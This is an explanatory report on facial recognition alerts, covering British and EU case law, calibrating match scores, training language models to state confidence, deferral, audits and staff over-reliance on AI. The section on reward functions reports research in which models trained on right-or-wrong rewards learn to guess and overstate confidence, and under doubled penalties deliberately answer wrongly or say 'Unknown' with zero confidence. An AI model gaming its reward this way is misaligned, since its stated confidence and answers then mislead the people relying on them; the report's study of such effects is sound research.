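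The other approach is to treat the score itself as the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a lender refused a German woman a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that the lender, not the agency's software, had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender couldn't explain the score, and the agency would say that it hadn't refused anyone a loan.

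A supplier of shop face recognition could face the same argument in the EU if guards nearly always follow its alerts. The argument might not succeed, because a court would also have to find that being told to leave a shop is serious enough. British courts may consider the *SCHUFA* ruling but don't have to follow it.

The new British law explicitly takes the first approach. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

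When the software is often wrong, how often staff agree with it can show whether they are really reviewing its alerts. If only 41% of alerts are correct, a reviewer who approves 95% is clearly not reviewing them. But if 99.5% are correct, a careful reviewer will approve about 199 in 200 and a careless one all 200, and nobody could tell them apart from a month's records. A court would then learn more from how long each review took, what evidence the reviewer saw besides the score, and how often she rejected false matches that her employer had planted as a test.

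### What the High Court decided about London's cameras

The data protection cases leave open when the police may use live face recognition. The main recent British ruling on that question is the High Court's judgment of 21 April 2026 in *Thompson and Carlo*. Shaun Thompson, whom London police had mistaken for his brother, brought the case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They relied on the rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights. A public authority may interfere with those rights only under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

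In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police on this point, because the force's policy didn't make clear whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could place cameras. Thompson and Carlo argued that London's policy of September 2024 still let officers put cameras in almost any crowded place. Holgate and Farbey rejected the claim.

They found that the policy limits cameras to three uses: crime or missing-person hotspots, security operations such as large events, and searches based on specific intelligence about someone's whereabouts. The force divides London into small hexagons. A hexagon counts as a crime hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local police area. Many of the people on a hotspot watchlist must have a link to the kinds of crime that made the place a hotspot. Officers must also assess whether each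 deployment is proportionate.

The claimants offered reports in which a professor estimated that the hotspot rule would allow cameras in 85% of London, or 62% on a revised calculation. The judges refused to admit them. In their view, a policy can cover a large area and still be clear about where it applies. That is logically correct, but the size of the area is still relevant to whether the policy is wise.

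### What the court was not asked

The claimants chose not to argue that the policy was disproportionate, meaning it interferes with people's rights more than its benefits justify. The judges therefore decided whether the rules were clear, but not whether London should scan millions of faces to find a few thousand people. The case included no claim under the police's equality duty, and the judges declined to rule on whether officers follow the policy in practice.

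The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) concludes that neither claimant's Convention rights "have been breached", but that conclusion doesn't cover the police's stop of Thompson. Officers stopped him under an earlier policy, and he withdrew that part of the claim when the force settled with him.

The court also did not consider what duties the police have to a person once the camera has flagged him. Holgate and Farbey remark that the claimants' barrister "suggested no specific safeguards against arbitrariness that are missing". Nobody asked them to decide, for example, whether officers who doubt a match must let the person walk on.

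Critics have focused on these gaps. William Page of Birmingham Law School writes on Inforrm, a media law blog, that the lawfulness of the policy now rests on "an incomplete legal analysis". Page regrets that the claimants barely developed their point about race, and notes that the judges treated the policy's application to permanent cameras as speculation. In *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks should*, Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues ask who will check that officers have reasonable suspicion when an alert contributes to a stop or arrest.

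They also quote evidence from the Equality and Human Rights Commission that the number of people correctly identified averaged 0.06% of the watchlist, or nine people for a list of 15,000. A court weighing proportionality would have to compare those nine with everyone the cameras scanned, and with what the same officers could have done elsewhere.

Ball (2026) reports in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* that Bernard Keenan, a lecturer at University College London, told him the judges had defined their inquiry so narrowly that the police were almost bound to win. Keenan thought this defensible as a strict matter of public law, but said it left campaigners without an obvious place to raise their wider concerns. His criticism has some merit where the judges refused to treat face recognition as more intrusive than it was in 2020. It is unfair about proportionality,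 because the claimants expressly declined to make that argument.

Barristers on the winning side have been fairly cautious too. *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026), a bulletin from 5 Essex Chambers, whose member Robert Talalay acted for the police, calls this the first British judgment to uphold police use of the technology on all grounds. But it says that the court didn't focus on whether that use was "necessary" under the Data Protection Act 2018, and that the issue is likely to come up again.

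### The appeal and a possible new law

Thompson said after the judgment that he would seek to appeal. Crowdfunder's *STOP mass facial recognition surveillance* shows that the campaign had raised £88,851 by early June 2026. By early December, no court appeared to have been publicly reported as ruling on permission to appeal or hearing the case. The High Court's ruling therefore stands, and other forces with similar policies can rely on it.

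Carlo wants the appeal to limit the cameras to the most serious cases, according to Big Brother Watch. That may be hard to achieve on the grounds argued so far, because a policy could allow cameras for minor offences and still be clear. Appeal judges are also often reluctant to hear an argument that the claimants deliberately left out the first time.

Big Brother Watch reports that the government has promised to put a legal framework for face recognition before Parliament, while also planning a fivefold increase in the technology's use. Parliament could require officers to tell a person immediately that a camera flagged him, ask for his side before demanding fingerprints, and let him go if they still doubt the match after a quick check of police records.

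## Training AI systems to state how sure they are

An officer who is supposed to let a man go when she doubts a match has to know which matches to doubt. Her screen may show a similarity score, but a score of 0.64 doesn't mean there is a 64% chance that he is the man on the watchlist. Software can give real probabilities if its developers check past scores against whether the matches were correct, or train it to state a confidence that reflects how often it is right.

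### Why 0.64 is not 64%

Face recognition software reduces each picture to a list of numbers and measures how alike two lists are. The US National Academies note that developers often scale this similarity score to run from 0 to 1. Computer Weekly reports that London's NEC software does this, with 1 meaning the highest similarity. The calculation doesn't measure how often two pictures with a given score show the same person. The BBC correspondent who joined a London watchlist scored only 0.7, although nobody doubted who she was.

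Each supplier scores similarity on its own scale. Police have used a threshold of 55 with Corsight's software and 0.64 with NEC's. The American company Aware uses a scale that isn't capped at 1 or 100. Aware's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a threshold of $S$ should produce a false match in one of every $10^S$ comparisons with the wrong person, so a threshold of 4 means one in 10,000. That is more informative than a bare similarity score, but it isn't the chance that a match is right. If a shop compared every visitor with 1,000 banned people at a threshold of 4, nearly 10% of visitors who weren't banned would be falsely matched.

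An expert witness made the same point to an American court in an affidavit published by the defence lawyers' association NACDL (2019). The witness wrote that a confidence score of 99% doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that the defendant is the person in the picture. The "93% match" that led Florida police to Robert Dillon wasn't a probability either.

A score can also make a match look weaker than it is. Nearly all of London's alerts at 0.64 or above have been correct, so an officer who read 0.64 as a 64% chance that the match was correct would usually be too doubtful. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) examines the kind of scores forensic scientists use to compare samples and concludes that only their order has meaning, so a higher score is stronger evidence, but two close scores may differ enormously in strength.

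### Turning a score into a probability

To convert scores, an operator needs past alerts for which somebody established the truth. Suppose a police force has 1,000 of them (the figures are invented):

| Score | Past alerts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 to 0.66 | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| 0.66 to 0.70 | 300 | 288 | 96% |
| Above 0.70 | 500 | 498 | 99.6% |

The force could show "85%" for a new alert that scores 0.65. To avoid a sudden jump at 0.66, it could fit a smooth curve instead, such as

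$$\text{probability} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bs)}}$$

where $s$ is the score and a computer picks $a$ and $b$ to fit the past results. With $a=-29.5$ and $b=48$, a score of 0.65 becomes 85% and a score of 0.64 becomes 77%. *FairCal* (2021) applies this approach to software that decides whether two pictures show the same face. Because the curve always rises, converting the scores doesn't change which alerts rank above others. It changes only the number that staff see.

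The curve works only where the mix of people stays the same. Forensic scientists therefore often convert a score to a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is when the pictures show the same person than when they don't. Suppose a score is 10,000 times more common among passers-by who are on the watchlist than among those who aren't. In a crowd where one person in 1,200 is listed, about the share estimated earlier for London's streets, the odds that the alert is right are about 8 to 1, or an 89% chance. At a railway station where one person in 100,000 is listed, an alert with the same score has a 9% chance of being right.

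### Checking whether stated confidence is right

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the alerts it marks 80%, about 80% should be correct. To test this, an operator can group past alerts by stated confidence and count the results, as in this invented example:

| Stated confidence | Alerts | Correct | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 5 points |
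| 70% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 400 | 300 | 75% | 15 points |
| 99% | 300 | 270 | 90% | 9 points |

This system is overconfident at every level. Researchers usually summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of alerts in each row. Here it is 11.2 percentage points. The bottom row matters most to the people flagged. Staff who act on alerts marked 99% without checking them expect to be wrong one time in 100, but they are wrong one time in ten.

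A system's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a guard decide which shopper to approach. This system is right 73.5% of the time overall, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it printed "73.5%" on every alert. The confidence also has to be higher for correct alerts than for false ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

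### How right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing

Converting scores afterwards suits face recognition. A language model that reads posts or payment messages can also state a percentage, and its developers can train it to get that percentage right. They often use reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more common. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

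If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that guessing is always the best strategy under such scoring, and find that most popular tests of language models use it. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong but still slightly outscored GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

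The rule also trains some models to overstate how sure they are. *SanSi* (2026), a paper about models that choose from fixed options, says such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". Suppose a model accurately gives "match" a probability of 70% and "no match" 30%, and picks its answer at random in those proportions. It will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it put all its probability on "match", it would be right 70% of the time.

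In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model made by Alibaba, on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. During training, its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model got better at mathematics but also became more overconfident.

### A penalty that makes honesty the best policy

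In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts by their squared error. If a forecaster states a probability $q$ of rain, the penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if it rains and $q^2$ if it doesn't. When the true probability is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the squared term is never below zero, so the penalty is lowest when $q=p$. If an alert has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.30 for stating 100%.

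The penalty must use the square of the distance between the stated figure and the outcome. If it used the distance itself, a system that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training would reward exaggeration.

For software that only has to give the probability that an alert is right, the squared penalty is enough. A model that also chooses its own answer can cheat, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, which costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding the usual point for a correct answer. A model that reports its confidence honestly then earns, on average,

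$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This grows with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

If developers double the penalty, an honest answer earns $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. On hard questions, the model would then do better to give a wrong answer on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that this happens in practice. They trained a small Qwen model to answer questions from supplied texts, some of which lacked the relevant passages. Doubling the penalty cut its accuracy from 20% to under 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on easy ones. With no reward for correct answers, its accuracy fell to almost zero, and it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

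### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence. Before training, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.53. Right-or-wrong rewards reduced it to 0.37 and the new reward to 0.03, with nearly the same accuracy under both. On six tests of other kinds, right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse, while the new reward roughly halved the original error, to 0.21.

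Lee and Lee (2026) later tried to improve on this in *RL-ARC* by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. They penalise confidence in both when the answer is wrong, and any difference between the two figures when it is right. They trained three models on mathematics, then tested them on mathematics and other subjects.

| Study and model | Test | Calibration error with right-or-wrong reward | With calibration reward | Accuracy with right-or-wrong reward | With calibration reward |
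|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Same model | Other subjects | 0.46 | 0.21 | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.18 | 56.9% | 56.5% |
| Same model | Other subjects | 0.50 | 0.16 | 47.6% | 47.3% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.15 | 66.6% | 66.1% |
| Same model | Other subjects | 0.48 | 0.17 | 47.2% | 51.6% |
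| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | Mathematics | 0.35 | 0.25 | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| Same model | Other subjects | 0.53 | 0.19 | 40.5% | 43.3% |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most cases, though the Llama model's accuracy in mathematics fell by nearly three points. With the original reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, it fell by more than seven.

Ma and colleagues offer an explanation for this trade-off. They prove that, in an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy tend to worsen calibration, and vice versa. They therefore reward the part of the text that works out the answer for accuracy and the part that states the confidence for calibration. They judge the stated confidence partly against the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question, which is a steadier target than a single right or wrong result. In mathematics, this training cut Qwen3-8B's calibration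 error from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy was about as high as with training that rewards only correct answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also derives its confidence targets from a model's own success rates.

Simply telling a model to think about its uncertainty helps much less. When Damani and colleagues gave the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards the same instructions to analyse its doubts, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers worked much better, with an error of 0.07, but the operator then has to run two models.

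All of these are small models answering quiz and mathematics questions, which have known answers, whereas it may take months to learn whether a fraud flag was right. Some evidence about larger models comes from Kalai and colleagues, who told four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but still answered too many. When the penalty was three or nine points, every model scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always said "I don't know" would have done. Newer models have since replaced these four and may do better.

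### Act, ask or dismiss

Once a system's stated probabilities are well calibrated, its operator can use them to decide how to handle each alert. Software that can only flag or not flag has to treat a doubtful case like a clear one. Deferral lets it pass doubtful cases to a person, so each alert can be acted on, referred or dismissed.

The boundaries depend on the harm each mistake does. Let $H$ be the harm of acting against the wrong person, $M$ the harm of letting the right one go, and $a$ the cost of asking, including any delay. If the alert has a probability $q$ of being right, acting costs $(1-q)H$ on average and dismissing costs $qM$. If asking always settles the matter, it is the cheapest choice when

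$$\frac{a}{M} < q < 1-\frac{a}{H}$$

Suppose wrongly throwing out a shopper is 20 times as bad as delaying one for a short check, and missing a banned shopper is ten times as bad as that delay. Staff should then dismiss alerts that are less than 10% likely to be right, act on those more than 95% likely to be right, and check everything in between. If the check takes so long that the delay is five times as bad, the range worth checking shrinks to between 50% and 75%. A quicker check therefore protects more people, even if the software stays the same.

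Developers can train a model to recommend acting only when it is sure enough. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model gets 75% credit for declining to answer, it does best to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If "ask" earned 95% credit, a model that flags shoppers would learn to recommend acting only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

Asking helps only if the person who gets the question knows or can find out something the software can't. A guard can look for a tattoo, and a payer can ring his builder. That person's workload also matters. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that hand cases to experts who can become overloaded. These systems have to learn how accurate each expert is from feedback that arrives late and only for some cases. A bank with one fraud analyst on duty on Friday evening faces the same risk of overload, because every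 extra case lengthens the wait for the others.

### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, can produce the same three results without needing calibrated probabilities. The software returns a set of possible answers, and the operator decides how often the set may leave out the true one. For face alerts with an error rate of 10%, it works like this:

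1. The operator collects past alerts that played no part in training and for which somebody knows the truth. Suppose there are 99.
2. For each one, a program subtracts the probability that the software gave to the true answer from 1. If the software gave "match" 80% and it was a match, the result is 0.20. A high number means the software was badly wrong.
3. The program sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.70.
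4. For each new alert, the software keeps every answer that would have a number of 0.70 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 30%.

| Probability of "match" | Probability of "no match" | Set | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | Match | Act |
| 60% | 40% | Match, no match | Ask |
| 20% | 80% | No match | Dismiss |

In the middle row, "match" is the more likely answer, and ordinary software would report only that. But the software has been wrong too often in cases like this, so both answers stay in the set and staff have to find out more.

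The guarantee holds because, if the new alert comes from the same source as the old ones, its number is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th lowest of the 99. With $n$ past alerts and an error rate of $\alpha$, the program takes the number in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

Staff could easily misread the 90% guarantee. It covers all the sets together, including those with both answers, which can never be wrong. If 600 of 1,000 alerts get both answers, all 100 permitted errors can fall among the other 400. A guard who acts when the set contains only "match" might then be wrong in a quarter of cases, even though the system meets the guarantee.

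An operator can protect innocent people more directly by running the procedure only on past false alerts. The software would include "no match" for at least 90% of the people it wrongly flags, and staff would ask about those people or dismiss the alert. With $n$ known false alerts, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$. London police counted 17 between January and mid-October 2026, which is enough for 5.6%. But at that rate, the cut-off would depend on the most convincing of the 17. If that alert had confused two brothers, staff might have to ask about almost everyone.

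### What a useful alert would contain

A bare probability tells a guard how worried to be, but not what to do about it. An alert would be more useful if it also gave the evidence on each side and the quickest check that would settle the matter. For the three cases that opened this account, it might look like this, with invented details:

| | Shopper | Payer | Person posting a video |
|---|---|---|---|
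| Probability | 60 of 100 alerts like this were right | 12 of 100 payments like this were scams | 70 of 100 matches like this broke the rules |
| Evidence for | Similar eyes, nose and jaw | Large sum, new recipient | 40 seconds of a registered song |
| Evidence against | Blurred picture, and the banned woman is much taller | He told the bank about a builder last week | She has licensed songs from this label before |
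| Quickest check | Look for the banned woman's neck tattoo | Ask him to ring the builder on an old number | Look her up in the label's list of licences |

The software could choose a check by estimating how likely each one is to move the case out of the "ask" range and how long it would take. Suppose the guard would see the tattoo on 95% of visits by the banned woman, but on only 1% of visits by other shoppers who set off the alert. If the guard sees it, the chance of a match rises from 60% to over 99%. If not, the chance falls to 7%. With the boundaries of 10% and 95% given earlier, either result moves the case out of the "ask" range, so the shopper doesn't have to show her driving licence.

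The system should list poor picture quality with the evidence against a match. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites a forensic standards body's advice that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and that 64 may be enough only in ideal conditions. The camera software can measure that distance, and a note that a picture has only 30 pixels between the eyes would give a guard a specific reason to look again.

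Researchers have tested parts of this design separately. They have used quiz questions to train language models to give probabilities that match how often their answers are right, and they have calibrated face scores on collections of photographs. The guarantee of conformal prediction rests on a mathematical proof. The complete alert is a proposal, and a shop would have to try it before relying on it, because staff may misread or ignore the percentage.

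### When conditions change

Calibration is measured on past cases, and it can fail when the system is used in new conditions. The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software on video from different days in central London. With the same threshold and largely the same volunteers, the software found 93% of listed people at Piccadilly Circus on one day in July 2022 and 84% on Oxford Street on another. This difference was slightly larger than the variation between demographic groups. Language models trained with right-or-wrong rewards also had a higher calibration error on unfamiliar subjects in all four of the comparisons given earlier. With calibration rewards, the error was higher in only two of the four, but in one of those it rose from 0.03 to 0.21.

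Software updates can cause the same problem, since a new version may give the same pair of pictures a different score. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told MPs that the laboratory's test of the NEC software was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system". An operator should refit the curve after every update.

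Police may also change the threshold. Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that no British law sets one, and that a director of the force suggested lowering it in an emergency such as an ongoing terrorist attack. The invented curve above would convert a score of 0.58 to 16%, but no past alerts support that figure because the force recorded only those scoring 0.64 or higher. Officers would be using the least reliable part of the curve when a mistake could be most dangerous. A force that wants this option should test lower scores with volunteers beforehand.

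Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because its guarantee depends on new alerts resembling the old ones. An operator can watch for this problem by counting how often the correct answer falls outside the predicted set. If a rate that should be 10% reaches 20%, staff should check every alert until they find out why.

### Right on average and wrong for a group

A system can be well calibrated across a whole population but poorly calibrated for some groups within it. Evidence of this comes from Cognitec's software, which British police use to search the Police National Database for people in still photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how often the software returned a candidate for someone who wasn't in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for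 Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

To see how this affects a displayed probability, suppose police run 1,000 searches for white people and 1,000 for Black women. Half of the people in each group are in the database, and the software finds 95% of those who are.

| | White people | Black women | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 475 | 475 | 950 |
| False results | 0.2 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
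| Chance that a result is right | 99.96% | 90.6% | 95% |

A screen that showed "95%" would be calibrated over all searches but wrong for both groups. For Black women, the true chance of an error would be nearly twice the 5% that figure implies.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false results in the laboratory's test. It also made the software miss more people, so that it found 87% of the Black people in the database and 98% of the Asian people. Police chiefs ordered a higher threshold after seeing the findings, but forces complained that it gave them too few leads, according to Biometric Update's *London police facial recognition expansion casts wide net*.

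A developer could fit a separate curve for each group, but the software would then have to guess each passer-by's race. Many people would find that offensive, and the software would sometimes guess wrong. *FairCal* instead sorts faces into clusters according to how the software represents them and calibrates each cluster separately, so nobody has to label anyone's race.

Even within a cluster of cases, a stated confidence is accurate only on average. If a man looks like his wanted brother, alerts marked 95% would be wrong about him every time, unless the software could use a note in the brother's entry or a record of earlier mistakes.

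### Outcomes that nobody sees

Every method described so far relies on knowing which past alerts were right, and often nobody knows. The UK government's *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, written for immigration officers, defines a "confirmed true alert" as one where officers have engaged with the person and established who she is. If they let her walk past, the alert is not confirmed. A bank that refuses a payment rarely learns whether it was a scam, and a platform hears mainly from uploaders who object. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists policing, financial audits and content moderation among the fields where researchers have encountered this problem.

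Reversal rates leave out the mistakes that nobody appeals, so software trained on them becomes overconfident. Suppose 80% of a platform's removals are right, and only one in ten uploaders whose posts were wrongly removed appeals and wins. If the platform counts every other removal as correct, its software will be trained as if 98% of removals were right. It will then state higher confidence, and staff will have less reason to check.

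Using scores to choose which cases to check creates another bias. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which scores run evenly from 0 to 1 and the true results average 0.5. If reviewers check every case with a score above 0.5 and very few of the rest, the average of the results they see approaches 0.75. Checking more cases in the same way doesn't fix this. Reviewers can correct the bias by giving every case some chance of being checked and accounting for that chance when they average the results.

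The software also makes mistakes about people it doesn't flag, and a record of alerts leaves these out. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) finds about 22 missed postings for every false positive in AI labels on LinkedIn job postings, so an audit of flagged postings alone would have overlooked most of the errors. Missed cases don't directly harm an innocent shopper, but an operator who never measures them can't work out how many more a higher threshold would miss. The operator may then refuse to raise the threshold for fear of missing many more cases, even when the actual increase would be small.

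### Random audits and logged overrides

In a random audit, a computer selects some cases by chance, and staff investigate them fully, whatever their scores. Suppose a bank holds 10,000 flagged payments. Its staff doubt 1,000 of the flags and investigate all of those, finding 300 mistakes. They also investigate a random tenth (900) of the other 9,000 and find 18 mistakes. Each of those 18 represents ten, so the bank can estimate 480 mistakes in total, or 4.8% of the flags. Dividing the mistakes found by the cases investigated would have given 16.7%, while investigating only the doubtful flags and assuming the rest were right would have given 3%.

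Police can audit alerts by selecting some that they were going to act on anyway and checking the records more fully before anyone approaches. They can't audit by stopping random passers-by, since that would impose the harm they are trying to measure. A bank can check its own alerts by ringing a random sample of the customers whose payments it is about to refuse.

Overrides supply evidence from the cases that staff found doubtful. A useful log would record the alert, the staff member's decision and her reason for it, the evidence she used, and anything learned later. The reason matters because an override doesn't prove that the software was wrong. "He showed a passport in another name" is good evidence of a false alert, "the noses are different" is weaker evidence, and "I was busy" isn't evidence about the match either way. If developers trained the software on all three alike, it would learn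 to copy the staff's habits, including any tendency to excuse people who look like them.

How developers train on this evidence depends on what they can see. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) recommends applying the scoring rule directly when the right answer is known, such as after a full audit. Reinforcement learning suits cases where only the result of the chosen action is visible. For example, a bank that sends a case to its fraud team may learn whether that team was right, but not whether the payer's branch would have done better.

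Audits take time to produce reliable figures, especially for alerts marked as nearly certain. If staff investigate 500 alerts marked 99% and find five errors, the number expected if the 99% is accurate, the true error rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. London police, with roughly 2,000 alerts a year, could gather 500 in three months if they investigated every one. A supermarket with one alert every three days would need four years, so it would have to pool its results with other branches. The probability on its guard's phone would then describe the average branch, which may be quite different from the guard's own.

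## Getting frontline staff to act on stated uncertainty

A probability shown on a guard's phone helps a shopper only if the guard treats a 60% alert differently from a 99% one. He won't if he thinks every alert identifies a thief. In November 2026, inspectors reported that some British police investigators had a similar misunderstanding about face matches.

### What investigators thought a match meant

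His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined searches of stored images, not live camera footage. Police submit a picture from CCTV or a phone, and the software lists the most similar faces in the Police National Database. The database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. An operator verifies a match and passes it to the investigating officer.

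Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) quotes the inspectorate's finding that some investigators didn't know facial recognition matches were "intelligence rather than evidence". Police use "intelligence" for information that suggests where to look, so officers should make further enquiries before they arrest anyone. The inspectors found that some investigators had made too few enquiries, and that in a small number of cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match. Some users had also searched with blurred pictures or pictures showing several faces.

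Police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). The figures don't show how often those matches were correct. Police don't always log their searches, so the small number of known cases may be an undercount.

The government had asked for the inspection after laboratory tests showed that the software made more errors for some ethnic groups. In its summary of those tests, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID*, it said that policing was confident its training and procedures protected the public from this bias. The inspectors' findings make that confidence look misplaced. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that Britain's data protection regulator had also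 found that forces needed to improve their training and make sure staff understood their responsibilities.

A doubt can also get lost between two people who both understand the software. An operator may consider a face only a possible match because the picture is poor and three other candidates scored almost as high. If her message to the investigator contains only a name and the word "match", he can't know this. She should include her doubts and tell him what he still has to check.

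### How a computer's verdict changes what people see

People who know that software makes mistakes can still follow its wrong advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training about AI to diagnose written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those given error-free advice.

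Experience only partly protects staff from being misled by a wrong AI suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

An experiment by Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) helps explain how this could happen with faces. In it, 376 volunteers rated how alike two faces were, and some were told that a computer or a person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. This label shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale. The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as people who saw no label, but they changed how much resemblance they required before accepting a match. A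 guard who sees the word "match" may therefore look at the faces just as carefully and still accept a weaker resemblance.

In five experiments by Carragher and Hancock (2023), face recognition software that was over 90% accurate still improved people's accuracy by 0.73 to 1.46 standard deviations, a large effect. But the people using it did worse than the software would have done alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs of faces that people usually judge correctly without help.

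Most participants in these face experiments were not professionals, but ordinary job training may make little difference. White and colleagues (2015) tested staff who used face recognition to screen Australian passport applications. The staff were no better than students at picking the right person from the software's list of candidates, and the students were wrong more than half the time. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

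### Percentages beside a match

Replacing the verdict with a number seems to help a little. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of faces, 90% of which showed the same person. Some participants saw only the software's verdict, while others saw its similarity score. The two groups were equally accurate, but people who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. The software got every pair right, so the experiment didn't test whether a low score would help people catch an error.

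Showing a confidence score can also do harm. In another 2025 experiment, 149 people played investigators comparing a suspect's picture with three candidates, to whom the researchers had randomly assigned high, medium and low confidence scores. Participants tended to think the candidate with the high score looked most like the suspect, even though the scores were meaningless. If the scores had been generally accurate, this tendency would usually have led participants to the right person, but it would also have made them less able to notice when a score was wrong.

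Radiologists have trouble with uncertain predictions too. When Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave them AI probabilities for findings on chest X-rays, the radiologists became no more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI's predictions were confident but got worse when they were uncertain. The researchers concluded that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated the two as independent when both came partly from the same image.

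A guard at a shop door can easily make the second mistake. The software raises an alert because two faces look alike, so most people it wrongly flags will also resemble the picture. An alert marked 85% has odds of about 5.7 to 1 of being right. A guard who sees the resemblance and thinks it is ten times more common among correct alerts than wrong ones would raise those odds to 57 to 1, or 98%. If it is really only 1.2 times more common, the chance that the match is right rises to just 87%. The guard would learn much more by checking something the software didn't use, such as the banned shopper's height.

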